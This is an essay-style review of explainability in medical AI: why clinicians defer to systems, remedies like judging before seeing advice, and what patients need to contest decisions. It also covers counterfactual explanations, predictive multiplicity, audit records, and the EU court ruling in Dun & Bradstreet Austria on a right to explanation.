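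Explanations do not always overcome reluctance to use a system either. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 45 emergency doctors received predictions from an accurate model, with Grad-CAM maps, while treating real patients. The doctors did not change their diagnoses. Access to a fluent language model also does not automatically improve a doctor's judgment. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did well on the same cases. A later trial found a modest improvement in decisions about patient care.

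### What a clinician needs in order to disagree

A clinician can review advice only if she has something to compare it with. The factory workers had a picture of a faultless board, and a dispatcher can ask the caller another question. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to check, and that junior staff and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong advice. This is a problem for hospitals that buy a system to make up for a shortage of specialists, because the staff who most need its advice are also the least able to tell when it is wrong.

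To catch wrong advice, a doctor also needs information that is independent of the system's. If a blood test in the record belongs to another patient, a doctor who relies on the same record will probably agree with the mistaken recommendation. An explanation that cites the test gives her a chance to notice that the result doesn't fit her patient, but only if she has examined him.

The radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' experiment took about ten seconds per X-ray whether or not they had a heat map. Senoner and colleagues count this in favour of the maps, which improved accuracy without slowing anyone down. But checking takes time, so the unchanged speed also suggests that the radiologists were not using the maps to check the network's output in any depth. The time limit does not explain their speed, because they had 35 minutes for 50 X-rays, or about 42 seconds each. A hospital that wants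 careful review has to give clinicians both the time and a reason to do it.

Finally, a clinician must be able to act on her disagreement. The law has tests for whether a professional can review advice independently, but a ward's daily routine may matter more. Suppose a doctor can accept a recommendation with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, and her manager receives a monthly list of rejections. She is formally allowed to override the system, but the extra writing and the manager's list give her reasons not to. If the hospital also asked her to write a sentence when she agreed, the two choices would be closer to equal.

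### Judging first, and other remedies

Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations can make people rely too much on a system, but reply that human explanations carry the same risk and that hospitals can reduce it. They describe "cognitive forcing", a term from Zana Buçinca and colleagues for measures that interrupt quick, habitual decisions. For example, the software could make a doctor wait 30 seconds for the advice, or require her to enter her own diagnosis first.

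Judging before seeing the system's advice is appealing because a doctor who has already written "heart failure" will notice that the system disagrees, whereas one who sees "pneumonia" first may never consider anything else. Once the hospital knows the true diagnosis, it can also use the recorded first answers to calculate how often its doctors abandon a correct answer for a wrong one, which it can't do from final decisions alone.

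But a doctor who judges first may also resist good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. Suppose that, with the persuasive explanation in the invented table, judging first raises the number of wrong recommendations that clinicians reject from 30 to 60, but lowers the number of correct ones they accept from 810 to 765. They now make 825 right decisions instead of 840. The hospital might still prefer this if the extra errors they catch are missed cancers and the good advice they reject would only have spared patients a second scan. Judging first would be a poor rule for a dispatcher, who has to decide quickly.

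Another remedy is to show doctors more than one answer. Federico Cabitza and colleagues include this in what they call frictional AI, which deliberately makes advice harder to accept. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, the two favourable results on wrong advice came from designs meant to counter over-reliance. One used frictional AI, and the other used contrasting explanations that its designers called "judicial". Ordinary heat maps produced no such result. But Spitzer's radiologists also saw several possible answers, and they followed wrong advice more than anyone else. The order may matter, since a ranked list still shows doctors which answer the system ranks first.

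A hospital could also have doctors review only some of a model's outputs. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023) compared doctors with a model that looks for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition, on chest X-rays. The doctors were more accurate when the model had low confidence, and the model was often more accurate when the doctors had low confidence. When the model read every X-ray first and passed the ones it was unsure about to doctors, the combination did better than either alone. This approach needs no explanations, but no doctor sees the X-rays the model is confident about, so the hospital would have to check a random sample of them for mistakes.

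Doctors might also benefit from knowing where a system tends to fail. Hatherley and colleagues suggest adding information about the training data, the system's weaknesses and unusual cases it handles badly. A warning that a model overdiagnoses pneumonia in patients over 80 would be easier to act on than a coloured patch over a bone. But someone has to discover the weakness first, and Jabbour and colleagues knew about the one in their study only because they had created it.

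### Learning from a system's reasons

The benefit discussed so far is catching errors in single cases. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, argue that transparency also helps doctors become better at their work. They call a system transparent if a doctor can in practice find out how it reached a recommendation, either by reading the model itself or through a highly faithful explanation of it. The considerations behind the recommendation can give her reasons to become more or less confident in her own view. If she weighs them as she would a colleague's argument, they argue, she will make better decisions and learn things she can use again, and her patients will benefit.

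In Lim and colleagues' main example, a doctor plans to give treatment X and the system recommends treatment Y. She sees that the patient's ethnicity contributed to the recommendation, looks into it, and changes her mind when she learns that people of that ethnicity are more likely to have a genetic disposition to a disease she had overlooked. Lim and colleagues admit that the patient would have done just as well if the doctor had deferred to an opaque system. But then she would have learned nothing for the next patient, and if the system had been wrong about the link with ethnicity, she could not have found out. They quote Kempt and Nagel, who say that a disagreement with an unexplainable system "is not resolved but merely decided in favour of one side".

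Medicine as a whole can learn in this way too. Lim and colleagues cite a model that predicted outcomes for cardiac arrest patients on a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. The model gave weight to creatinine, a measure of kidney function, and researchers then developed a new score that included creatinine to help decide who should receive the treatment. They still had to find out why creatinine mattered. A model can also rely on something that predicts an outcome without causing it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model of deaths in intensive care in which a priest's visit strongly predicted that the patient would soon die. Any doctor can see why, and can see that the prediction would fail if the hospital offered such visits to everyone.

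Lim and colleagues claim only that this is one reason to prefer transparent systems, and that greater accuracy could outweigh it. They leave open whether anyone can build faithful enough explanations for the most powerful models.

The experiments also suggest that doctors may not engage critically even when they can. Jabbour's clinicians could see that a model was relying on bone density, but this did not help them. The doctor in Lim and colleagues' example succeeds because she investigates, which the radiologists who spent ten seconds on each X-ray did not do. Critical engagement seems more likely in a teaching session or a weekly case meeting, where several doctors can discuss why a system disagreed with them. None of the trials described here followed doctors long enough to see whether explanations improved their own judgment, so the benefit that Lim and colleagues describe remains plausible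 but untested.

### From diagnoses to choices about values

All these experiments had an answer key, so researchers could count how often people followed wrong advice. A recommendation to stop treatment has none.

Researchers could still run such an experiment on moral questions that are largely settled. For example, they could give 200 doctors advice to transfuse a competent adult who has refused blood, show half of them an explanation, and compare how many in each group reject the advice. The result would show whether explanations help doctors catch a clear violation of a patient's rights, but not whether they help doctors choose between years of life and time spent waiting.

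Automation bias may well be stronger for value-laden advice. If people defer more when an output is hard to check, they would probably defer most on questions that no scan or blood test can answer. Krügel and colleagues' trolley experiment is consistent with this, since ChatGPT's advice changed people's judgments about as much without an argument as with one. However, the participants were not clinicians deciding about their own patients, and a doctor who has dealt with many refusals of treatment may have firmer views than someone facing a moral dilemma for the first time in a survey.

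Doctors can check some of these choices better than they can check a shadow on an X-ray, because they can ask the patient. Suppose a faithful explanation showed that the system in Holm's example recommended removing both breasts because it gave nearly all the weight to survival. The doctor could ask the patient whether she would give survival that much weight. If she would accept a somewhat higher risk to avoid the operation, they can tell that the recommendation is wrong for her without finding a mistake in the system's medical predictions.

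Asking patients will not settle who should get a pair of lungs, since Ana and Ben both want them. Having doctors rank patients before they see the score could still help if they also record their reasons. A doctor who ranked Ana first and then sees that the score favours Ben can find out why the two rankings differ. If she thinks Ana is sicker than the score indicates, she can order another test. If she thinks urgency should count for more, no test will help, and she has to raise this with the people who chose the weights.

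## What patients need to question or contest a decision

A doctor can ask a patient how much survival matters to her, but she can answer usefully only if she knows how much weight the recommendation gives to survival. She may also want to reject the recommendation altogether, because it relies on a mistake about her or because she disagrees with what the system is designed to achieve. She needs different information for each objection, and an explanation of how the system reached its output provides only some of it.

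### Whether a treatment fits the patient's values

Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, compare two patients, Hal and Sal, who both have cancer and three weeks to live. Chemotherapy would give each of them another six months but cause great suffering. Hal has settled his affairs and would be better off staying comfortable than living longer. Sal's daughter will give birth in six months, and Sal wants to be there. Chemotherapy would therefore be good for Sal and bad for Hal, although the medical facts are the same.

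Their argument against black boxes has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Doctors and patients ought to decide on treatment together.
2. They do this properly only if the treatment fits the patient's values as well as any available option, and the patient can see why it does.
3. A black box that recommends a treatment without a rationale does not let the patient see this.
4. So a doctor who simply follows a black box is not deciding properly with the patient.

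Hal and Sal show why the treatment has to fit the patient's values, but it is less obvious that the patient must understand why it fits. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a doctor who tells a patient that he has known her for thirty years, knows what she cares about, and has picked the best option for her. He is right, and she has good reason to believe him. Muralidharan and colleagues still object, because he has taken over a decision about her body.

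Whether he has done so seems to depend on whether she asked him to choose. A patient who says "you know me, you decide" is using her authority. Premise 2 is therefore more plausible if it requires only that patients can get the reasons when they want them. Muralidharan and colleagues come close to this when they say that patients are entitled to understanding.

One way to make a system fit patients' values is to ask for their preferences first and include those in the calculation. Muralidharan and colleagues think this would help but could not cover everything that matters. A form that covered every important event in a patient's life would be impractically long, and her answers might change if her daughter turned out to be pregnant.

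In their main example, a woman with advanced cancer wants to live until her granddaughter is born in six months. A system designed to maximise quality-adjusted life-years, which count time in poor health as a fraction of the same time in good health, recommends palliative care. This could happen if, for example, she would live for four months at 80 percent of full quality without chemotherapy and for seven months at 40 percent with it. Palliative care would then score higher, with 3.2 quality-adjusted months against 2.8, but only chemotherapy would let her meet her granddaughter.

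Here too, Muralidharan and colleagues propose a second program that writes justifications, but it would also state what a patient would have to value for the recommendation to make sense. In this case, it writes that chemotherapy would add only six months and moderately reduce her quality of life. Her doctor checks the medical claims. She replies that she would put up with the discomfort to see the birth, and they choose chemotherapy. As before, the justification need not describe what led the black box to its answer.

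That could be dangerous for this patient. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that the system might have recommended palliative care because it predicted that she would die before the birth even with chemotherapy. If the second program mentioned only discomfort, she might decide to accept the discomfort and go through chemotherapy without learning that she would probably miss the birth anyway. She needs to know how long the system predicts she would live with each treatment, and that part of the explanation has to be faithful so that she can apply her own values to it.

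This suggests that software should estimate the medical facts and leave the weighing of values to people. Muralidharan and colleagues reply that hospitals already had systems that weigh values and that these were unlikely to disappear. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". This is a good reason to demand justifications from such systems, but not to prefer them to systems that only make predictions.

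Muralidharan and colleagues also argue that a faithful explanation can mislead a patient. Suppose LIME reveals that a system recommended palliative care for Hal largely because he plays badminton. He might reject the advice as absurd, even though he loves food and would hate the nausea and mouth sores that chemotherapy causes. They think rejecting it for that reason would be irrational, and that withholding the explanation from him would not be paternalistic. They are right about Hal's own choice if his doctor can confirm the side effects without the system. But someone should still find out that the system relies on badminton, because it could recommend palliative care to another player who needs chemotherapy.

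### What patients say they want to know

People may be owed reasons even when they cannot use them to change the decision. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) says that one purpose of giving reasons in law is to treat the person as someone with dignity who can think about the decision. It quotes Jerry Mashaw's view that unreasoned coercion "denies our moral agency and our political standing". Reasons may matter even more when no appeal is possible, as with a supreme court's judgment, because the person can still criticise the decision in public. On this view, a hospital that refuses a patient without giving a reason can wrong her even if the refusal is medically correct. A false reason would hardly show her more respect, since she would be thinking about something that played no part in the decision.

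Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries for *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*. The patients generally favoured AI in healthcare, but they preferred explainable systems and wanted doctors to lead the decisions. The sample was not random, so the survey cannot show how common these views are among patients in general.

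*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports two studies that seem to conflict on how much accuracy patients would give up for an explanation. In a survey of dermatology patients, explainability accounted for 26.6 percent of their preferences between systems and accuracy for 20.6 percent. About 42 percent said they would not rely on a system if neither they nor their doctor could trace its decisions. But when members of UK citizens' juries had to choose between a more accurate healthcare system and a more explainable one, 86 to 92 percent chose the more accurate one. They preferred explainability in other fields, such as criminal justice.

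Both results could be right. In a survey like the first, the weight people give to accuracy depends on how much the systems differ in it, and few people would care much whether a system was 90 or 91 percent accurate. Neither study covered what patients would need if they thought a decision about them was wrong.

Smaller studies give a better idea of what patients want to hear. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 28 of 42 participants thought it important for their care team to tell them about every use of AI. In discussion, though, some were happy not to hear about its use in scheduling appointments. In *Patients' experiences and attitudes toward the use of real‐time artificial intelligence‐assisted colonoscopy*, patients similarly suggested that any information should be brief and proportionate to the consequences. Some patients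 did not want to know at all. One man in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said he doesn't ask a plumber what tools he uses. Another wanted his doctor to tell him, so that he would know AI had influenced the doctor's opinion.

Patients ask for more than explanations of outputs. Participants in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* wanted to know what the AI had contributed and how accurate it was, and one wanted to hear about it before the appointment. Participants in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* wanted to be able to dispute or correct a recommendation, and were uncomfortable relying on one whose rationale they couldn't assess.

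A hospital could meet most of these wishes by giving every patient a brief notice when AI affects an important decision, and a fuller record to anyone who asks. But a notice gives patients no power over the decision. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* notes that "consent is not contestability". A patient can agree to the use of a system and still have no way to question what it recommends.

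### Changing the outcome or challenging it

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Sandra Wachter and colleagues, lists three aims for explanations: to help people understand a decision, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what they could change to get a different result. Recourse means changing something to get a different decision next time, while contestability is the ability to challenge the decision already made with evidence that could overturn it.

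Suppose Ruth has had a stroke, and her hospital offers an intensive rehabilitation programme to patients who have more than a 50 percent chance of walking unaided afterwards. A model estimates her chance at 41 percent, so the hospital refuses her a place. She learns that smoking counted against her. If she smokes, she could stop and apply again, an option known as recourse. If she gave up five years ago but her record still lists her as a smoker, she has grounds to contest the refusal.

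Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that recourse assumes that the original decision was sound, and that both sides usually want it to succeed. Contesting a decision is adversarial, because a hospital may not want its mistakes exposed. Recourse and contesting also tend to involve different features, because advice about recourse is useful only if it concerns something a patient can change, such as smoking, while some of the best grounds for contesting concern things she can't easily change, such as race or sex. Offering recourse to a patient with a valid complaint implies that she is the one who has to change.

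Recourse can also fail by changing the decision without improving the patient's condition. A counterfactual may show that Ruth would have got a place with a stronger grip, but exercising her hands might improve her score without helping her to walk. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore describe recourse as changing both the decision and the fact it is meant to track. For example, a loan applicant should become able to repay the loan as well as get it.

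### Errors that may belong to someone else

Freiesleben and colleagues explain what a successful challenge would have to show by distinguishing three decisions. Let y be 1 if Ruth would walk unaided after the programme and 0 if not. Let p(x) be the true proportion of patients with her features who would walk unaided, and let τ be the threshold of 0.5. The model's estimate of p(x) is p̂(x̃), where x̃ denotes the features in her record, which may be wrong.

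- With perfect foresight, the hospital would offer her a place if y = 1.
- Going by her true features, it should offer her a place if p(x) > τ.
- In practice, it offers her a place if p̂(x̃) > τ.

A challenge can then succeed at four levels, listed here from the strongest grounds for overturning the refusal to the weakest.

| Level | What Ruth would have to show |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would in fact walk unaided |
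| Epistemic contestability | Her true features warrant a place |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about somebody like her |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for somebody like her |

If 30 percent of patients with Ruth's features would walk, the hospital's rule warrants refusing all of them, including those who would have benefited. Ruth cannot know in advance whether she would benefit, so in most cases the best she can do is show that her features warrant a place.

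Freiesleben and colleagues argue that counterfactuals, LIME and a related method called Anchors reach only the two weakest levels, even with correct rules of thumb. One such rule is that nearly identical people should get the same decision. In their test on German credit data, a model refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same applicant for 1,382. If the rule applies, one of those decisions must be wrong, but it could be the acceptance.

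They prove the point with an invented model, which can stand in for the hospital's. Each patient has a recovery score between 0 and 1 that equals their true chance of walking. For scores below 0.5, the model mistakenly predicts double that chance.

| | Refused patient | Her counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of walking | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Model's estimate | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Model's decision | Refuse | Offer a place |
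| Warranted decision | Refuse | Refuse |

The refused patient is right that the model treats two similar people differently. But if the hospital corrected the error, she would still have no place, and the person with a score of 0.26 would lose theirs.

LIME can expose a different conflict. For scores above 0.5, the same model's estimate is 2 − 2x, which falls as the true chance x rises. LIME would show that a better recovery score counts against the patient, which any doctor would see is wrong. Yet a patient with a score of 0.60 gets an estimate of 0.80, and because both are above the threshold, the error doesn't affect her place.

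Anchors searches for conditions under which a model nearly always gives the same answer to similar cases. It might report that the model refuses nearly everyone over 80, while doctors know that anyone who can already stand unaided deserves a place. If enough patients over 80 can stand unaided, the model must be refusing some it should accept. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that this too shows only that the model is wrong about some similar case, not necessarily the patient's own. That is correct if Ruth can't stand unaided. If she can, and the doctors' rule is right, the decision to refuse her breaks that rule, and she can show this without Anchors.

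### Wrong records and overlooked facts

Ruth has a much better case if her record is wrong. Suppose it lists her as having used a wheelchair before her stroke, but that entry belongs to another patient with the same name. When the hospital removes the entry and runs the model again, her estimate rises from 0.41 to 0.63. As Freiesleben and colleagues note, the hospital could then defend its refusal only by doubting the model it relies on. To make this case, Ruth needs to see the information the model used and get a new estimate based on the corrected information.

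A patient doesn't need an explanation of the output to find an error in her data. Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong figure for her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual explanation might tell her that she would qualify with a ratio below a certain level, and she could notice that hers is already lower. But the bank might instead give her a counterfactual about her savings, which would leave the error hidden. Asking her to check her file would be easier and more reliable.

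The record can also be accurate but incomplete. If Ruth took her first unaided steps yesterday and the model has no feature for this, the hospital should still consider it. Freiesleben and colleagues base this on the principle of total evidence, under which beliefs should rest on all available evidence. They also give a proof that using more features never raises the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the predictions make the best possible use of them.

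However, that proof works only for a threshold of 0.5. If 100 patients each have a 20 percent chance of benefiting and the threshold is 0.25, the hospital refuses them all and makes 20 mistakes. A new test shows that half of them have a 30 percent chance and the other half 10 percent. The hospital now accepts the first 50, of whom 35 don't benefit, and refuses the other 50, of whom 5 would have. Its mistakes double to 40. But a threshold of 0.25 implies that missing a patient who would benefit is three times as bad as wasting a place, so the harm falls from 60 to 50. New evidence therefore still helps, as long as the hospital weighs mistakes the way its threshold implies.

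An explanation can help a patient realise which overlooked fact matters. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan, for whom a model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue. According to the counterfactual explanation, his risk would not be high if he weren't vegan, presumably because vegan diets are often low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual link does not apply to him. This is a good reason to look at his case again, though the prediction may still be right, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness.

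A patient will find it hard to prove that a new fact would change the answer, because the hospital has no model that includes it. She usually has to negotiate, persuading someone that the fact is important. That person should not settle the matter by asking the system again. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* cites a test of ten language models in which simply asking "Are you sure?" made their diagnoses less accurate overall, so if a chatbot changes its answer when Ruth objects, that is not evidence that she was right.

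### When equally good models disagree

Ruth may also be able to show that another model, just as good as the hospital's, would have given her a place. Some of the choices developers make when they train a model are arbitrary, such as the random numbers that set the starting weights. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different results for some people, which is known as predictive multiplicity.

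Suppose the hospital trains 20 models in the same way, varying only choices of this kind. Thirteen refuse Ruth and seven offer her a place. If her features warrant a place, the 13 that refuse her are wrong, or 65 percent. If they warrant a refusal, the other seven are wrong, or 35 percent. So at least 35 percent of the models are wrong about her, whichever answer is right. Freiesleben and colleagues state the general result as

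P(a model is wrong about her) ≥ min{ P(a model accepts her), P(a model refuses her) }

where P is the probability over models that the same training process could produce, and her features are recorded correctly.

The 35 percent figure describes what would happen if the hospital picked a model at random, not the chance that Ruth's refusal is wrong. The hospital has already picked a model, and she was refused under that model. The refusal is wrong if 60 percent of patients with her features would walk and right if 30 percent would, but the split among the models doesn't show which is true. To estimate the chance that her refusal is wrong, the hospital would need other evidence, such as how often refusals proved unwarranted for past patients on whom its models were similarly split.

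Agreement among the models also does little to show that they are right. If all 20 models refused Ruth, the formula would put the minimum share of wrong models at zero, but they could all have learned the same mistake from the same records. Twenty models trained on the old pneumonia data, for example, might all have treated asthma as a sign of low risk. The 35 percent figure is also only an estimate, since another 20 models might have split ten to ten.

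Freiesleben and colleagues think this kind of disagreement can be enough to overturn a decision. It does show that the decision to refuse Ruth depended partly on an arbitrary choice. The hospital can't defend the refusal by citing its model's accuracy, since the seven models that accept her are equally accurate. But the 13 that refuse her are just as accurate, so it would be odd to conclude that she must have a place. It makes more sense to have a specialist examine her. If the 20 estimates lie between 0.45 and 0.55, hers is a close case, and the specialist may reasonably decide it either way. If they range from 0.1 to 0.9, the models probably haven't learned enough about patients like her, and further tests are more likely to help.

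Ruth can use any of this only if the hospital tells her how the models split. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend choosing the other models at random, without looking at her features, because a hospital could otherwise pick models that agree with it. They accept that training and checking many models would be expensive.

### What is enough for a review

Huang and Grote set a lower standard for contestability. They require only enough evidence to start a review, which can be less than the evidence needed to overturn a decision. A counterfactual that reveals an error near Ruth's case might meet this standard, although Freiesleben and colleagues are right that it can't settle what the hospital should do. The two positions are therefore closer than they appear.

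Counterfactuals are most useful when a decision takes into account something the rules forbid. If Ruth would have got a place had she been a man, her sex affected the decision about her and not just the decision about a neighbour. As with race in Tom's queue, the complaint is that her sex counted at all, and the counterfactual is direct evidence that it did. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside, which makes explanations look less useful for contesting decisions than they are.

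Even with a counterfactual explanation, a person may need other evidence to contest a decision. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected for low-skilled jobs after he did badly on personality tests. If he would have got an interview with a better result, the test made the difference. To contest the rejections, he also had to connect the result to his bipolar disorder and show that the disorder was irrelevant to the work. Reports from earlier jobs helped him do this, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might not have such reports.

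The person also needs the right counterfactual, which an institution has little reason to provide. A hospital could truthfully tell Ruth that she would have got a place if she were ten years younger, without telling her that she would also have got one if she were a man. Combinations of features make this harder. Being white or being a man might not have helped a job applicant on its own, but being both might have. With ten yes-or-no features that ought not to count, there are 1,023 combinations to check.

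Huang and Grote suggest letting people put their own questions to the model, which would make it harder for an institution to choose only harmless explanations. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to try different inputs, mainly to see the effect of correcting their records. Institutions would have to limit the number of questions, because somebody who asked enough could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people.

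A patient who can ask only a few questions needs to know which ones to ask. Huang and Grote compare her to someone with an unexplained headache, who knows her own habits but not which of them matter, and needs a doctor to ask about the relevant ones. They support Kate Vredenburgh's suggestion of case workers who would know the system and the law and could help people find grounds for a challenge, though this would be expensive. Some critics would prefer independent bodies to test systems, as regulators test medicines, but Huang and Grote point out that this takes the decision away from the individual. A hospital needs both case workers and independent testing, because general testing would not reveal that Ruth's record wrongly lists another patient's wheelchair.

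### Challenging the values and the threshold

With the evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues describe, a patient can only hold the hospital to its own standards. They call a decision "normatively correct" if it achieves the decision-maker's aim, whether or not that aim is good. This has a practical advantage, because a hospital can hardly object to being judged by its own rule. But suppose Ruth's record is right, the models agree, and her true chance of walking is 41 percent. Under the formal account she has nothing to contest, even if she thinks the rule is wrong.

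Ruth might object to the outcome the system was built to predict. Perhaps she would be content to use a wheelchair if the programme helped her to dress herself and live at home. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* says that patients should be able to question a system's objective as well as its result, since a system set up from an insurer's point of view may favour different outcomes from one set up from a patient's. To make this objection, Ruth needs to know that the model predicts only walking, which a list of the features that lowered her score would not tell her.

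Ruth might instead object to the threshold. At 0.5, the hospital treats a wasted place and a missed recovery as equally bad. At 0.4, Ruth would get in, and the hospital would treat a missed recovery as one and a half times as bad as a wasted place. She needs to know where the threshold is, who chose it and why, and what a different one would change. For example, the hospital might calculate that lowering the threshold to 0.4 would admit another 25 patients, of whom about 11 would walk unaided. It would then have to say whether it can't afford 25 more places or doesn't think 11 recoveries are worth the cost, and people could dispute either answer.

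Huang and Grote would say these objections are about whether using the model is justified at all, which they separate from contesting an individual decision. The distinction is useful because the two kinds of challenge require different information. But if the hospital's complaints procedure dealt only with mistakes, Ruth would have no way to pursue her objections there.

How a hospital should respond also depends on whom the decision affects. The woman who wants to see her granddaughter can have chemotherapy as soon as she explains why, because the choice is mainly about her own life. But Ruth is competing for a limited number of places. If the hospital lowered the threshold for her alone, another patient with a 41 percent chance who had not complained would still not get a place. Her objection should therefore go to whoever can change the rule for everyone, and the other patients affected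 by a change should also have a chance to be heard.

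## What regulators and courts can examine

Ruth has one complaint about her own file and another about a rule the hospital applies to everyone, and the people who could act on them need different evidence for each. To review one decision, they need the information the system had about the person, the result it gave, and what staff did with that result and why. To review a system, they need to know how its developers designed and tested it and how often it is wrong for different groups. They also need logs of what the system and its users have done over time.

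Some faults show up only when a reviewer compares many decisions. Suppose a model that predicts death within a year identifies 90 percent of the dying men but only 80 percent of the dying women. A reviewer who reads the file of one woman it missed can't detect this gap, because the model misses some men too. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual significance level, she would need the records of about 200 dying patients of each sex. Each record would have to include the patient's score, sex and outcome over the following year, so the hospital would have to keep its logs for at least that long.

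### Records of the whole process

Cobbe and colleagues designed their reviewability framework to serve both kinds of review. It draws on English administrative law, which does not place a general duty on public bodies to explain their decisions. Judges mostly examine whether the body made a decision properly, rather than whether the decision was right. An official must not hand the whole decision to someone else, ignore relevant information, consider irrelevant information or rely on a factual mistake.

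A court can apply most of these rules to software without understanding the model. For example, a judge could check whether an organ formula considers something irrelevant, such as owning a red sports car, by reading the list of features its designers chose. This works less well for features that stand in for others, because a judge can't tell from a list that includes postcodes how closely they track race.

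The framework divides automated decision-making into four stages and twelve steps, each of which may need records. The last column of the table gives examples for Ruth's hospital.

| Stage | Steps | A useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | Why the hospital chose walking as the outcome to predict |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Error rates for women and for older patients |
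| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Ruth's data, her score, the threshold that day and who approved the refusal |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Earlier complaints and what the hospital changed |

Cobbe and colleagues insist on records of what people did, because written procedures often differ from practice. If the hospital's manual requires a doctor to consider every refusal, but the log records one doctor approving 60 refusals in a minute, the manual is poor evidence that anybody considered Ruth's.

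Cobbe and colleagues also say the information should be accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the body that will judge it. A hospital that buys its software must also make sure its contract entitles it to the supplier's records. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who could not find out how a system had calculated rental subsidies, because another company owned the system and claimed intellectual property in it.

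Detailed records have drawbacks. Logs about patients could expose private information or attract police interest, and incomplete logs may misdirect blame. The organisation under review writes most of the records, so it can make its choices look better than they were. Records made before anyone complains are harder to tailor, which is a reason for the law to require them in advance. Cobbe and colleagues accept that records will not reveal everything about a company's business model or power. They argue for their framework but do not test it, so their work does not show how many more faults reviewers would find with such records than without them.

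### The right to an explanation in Europe

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's main data protection law, protects people from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to see the data held about them and, for decisions of this kind, to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

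Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, since the word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, which is not binding. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, found that she could not afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and the agency went to court, claiming trade secrecy.

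In October 2019, the Austrian court ruled in CK's favour. The agency had told her that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting", which did not help her understand her score. But Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, even though the agency had told her nothing new. She then challenged the council's decision.

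The next court suspected that what the agency had told CK was also untrue. The information it sent her, including a score, suggested her credit was very good, but the assessment that lost her the contract found she could not pay €10 a month. The court's expert thought CK needed her own data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which people receive the same value. He also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account against other cases.

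The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation. The agency has to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and in plain language, however complex the calculation. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

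The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation. A sensible justification written afterwards would meet this requirement only if it also described what the agency did. The suggestion about different data is less demanding because it seems to allow a counterfactual explanation, and the organisation could still choose a harmless one.

The right to see one's data, which the Court of Justice of the European Union treated as separate from the right to an explanation, is more useful for finding factual mistakes. It would let Ruth discover that her record includes the other patient's wheelchair. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European law already gives people some rights to the evidence they need to overturn a decision. The court's judgment supports this for incorrect data. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether equally accurate models would have disagreed, since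 an agency that used one model can describe what it "actually applied" without training any others.

The Court also rejected an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would reveal a business secret. A company that claims a secret must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. This may be the most useful part of the judgment for reviewing black boxes, because an authority with the right experts could compare the explanation with the formula even if CK never saw the formula.

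The court sent the case back to Vienna without deciding whether CK should have had the phone contract. More than five years had passed since the first Austrian court ruled that she was entitled to better information.

Many medical decisions fall outside these rules because a doctor makes the final choice. An earlier judgment narrowed this gap for credit. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. A patient whose doctors nearly always follow a supplier's score could make a similar argument, though a court would have to extend the reasoning from contracts to treatment. Article 22 also allows solely automated decisions to use sensitive data, including health data, only with explicit consent or for reasons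 of substantial public interest, and with suitable safeguards.

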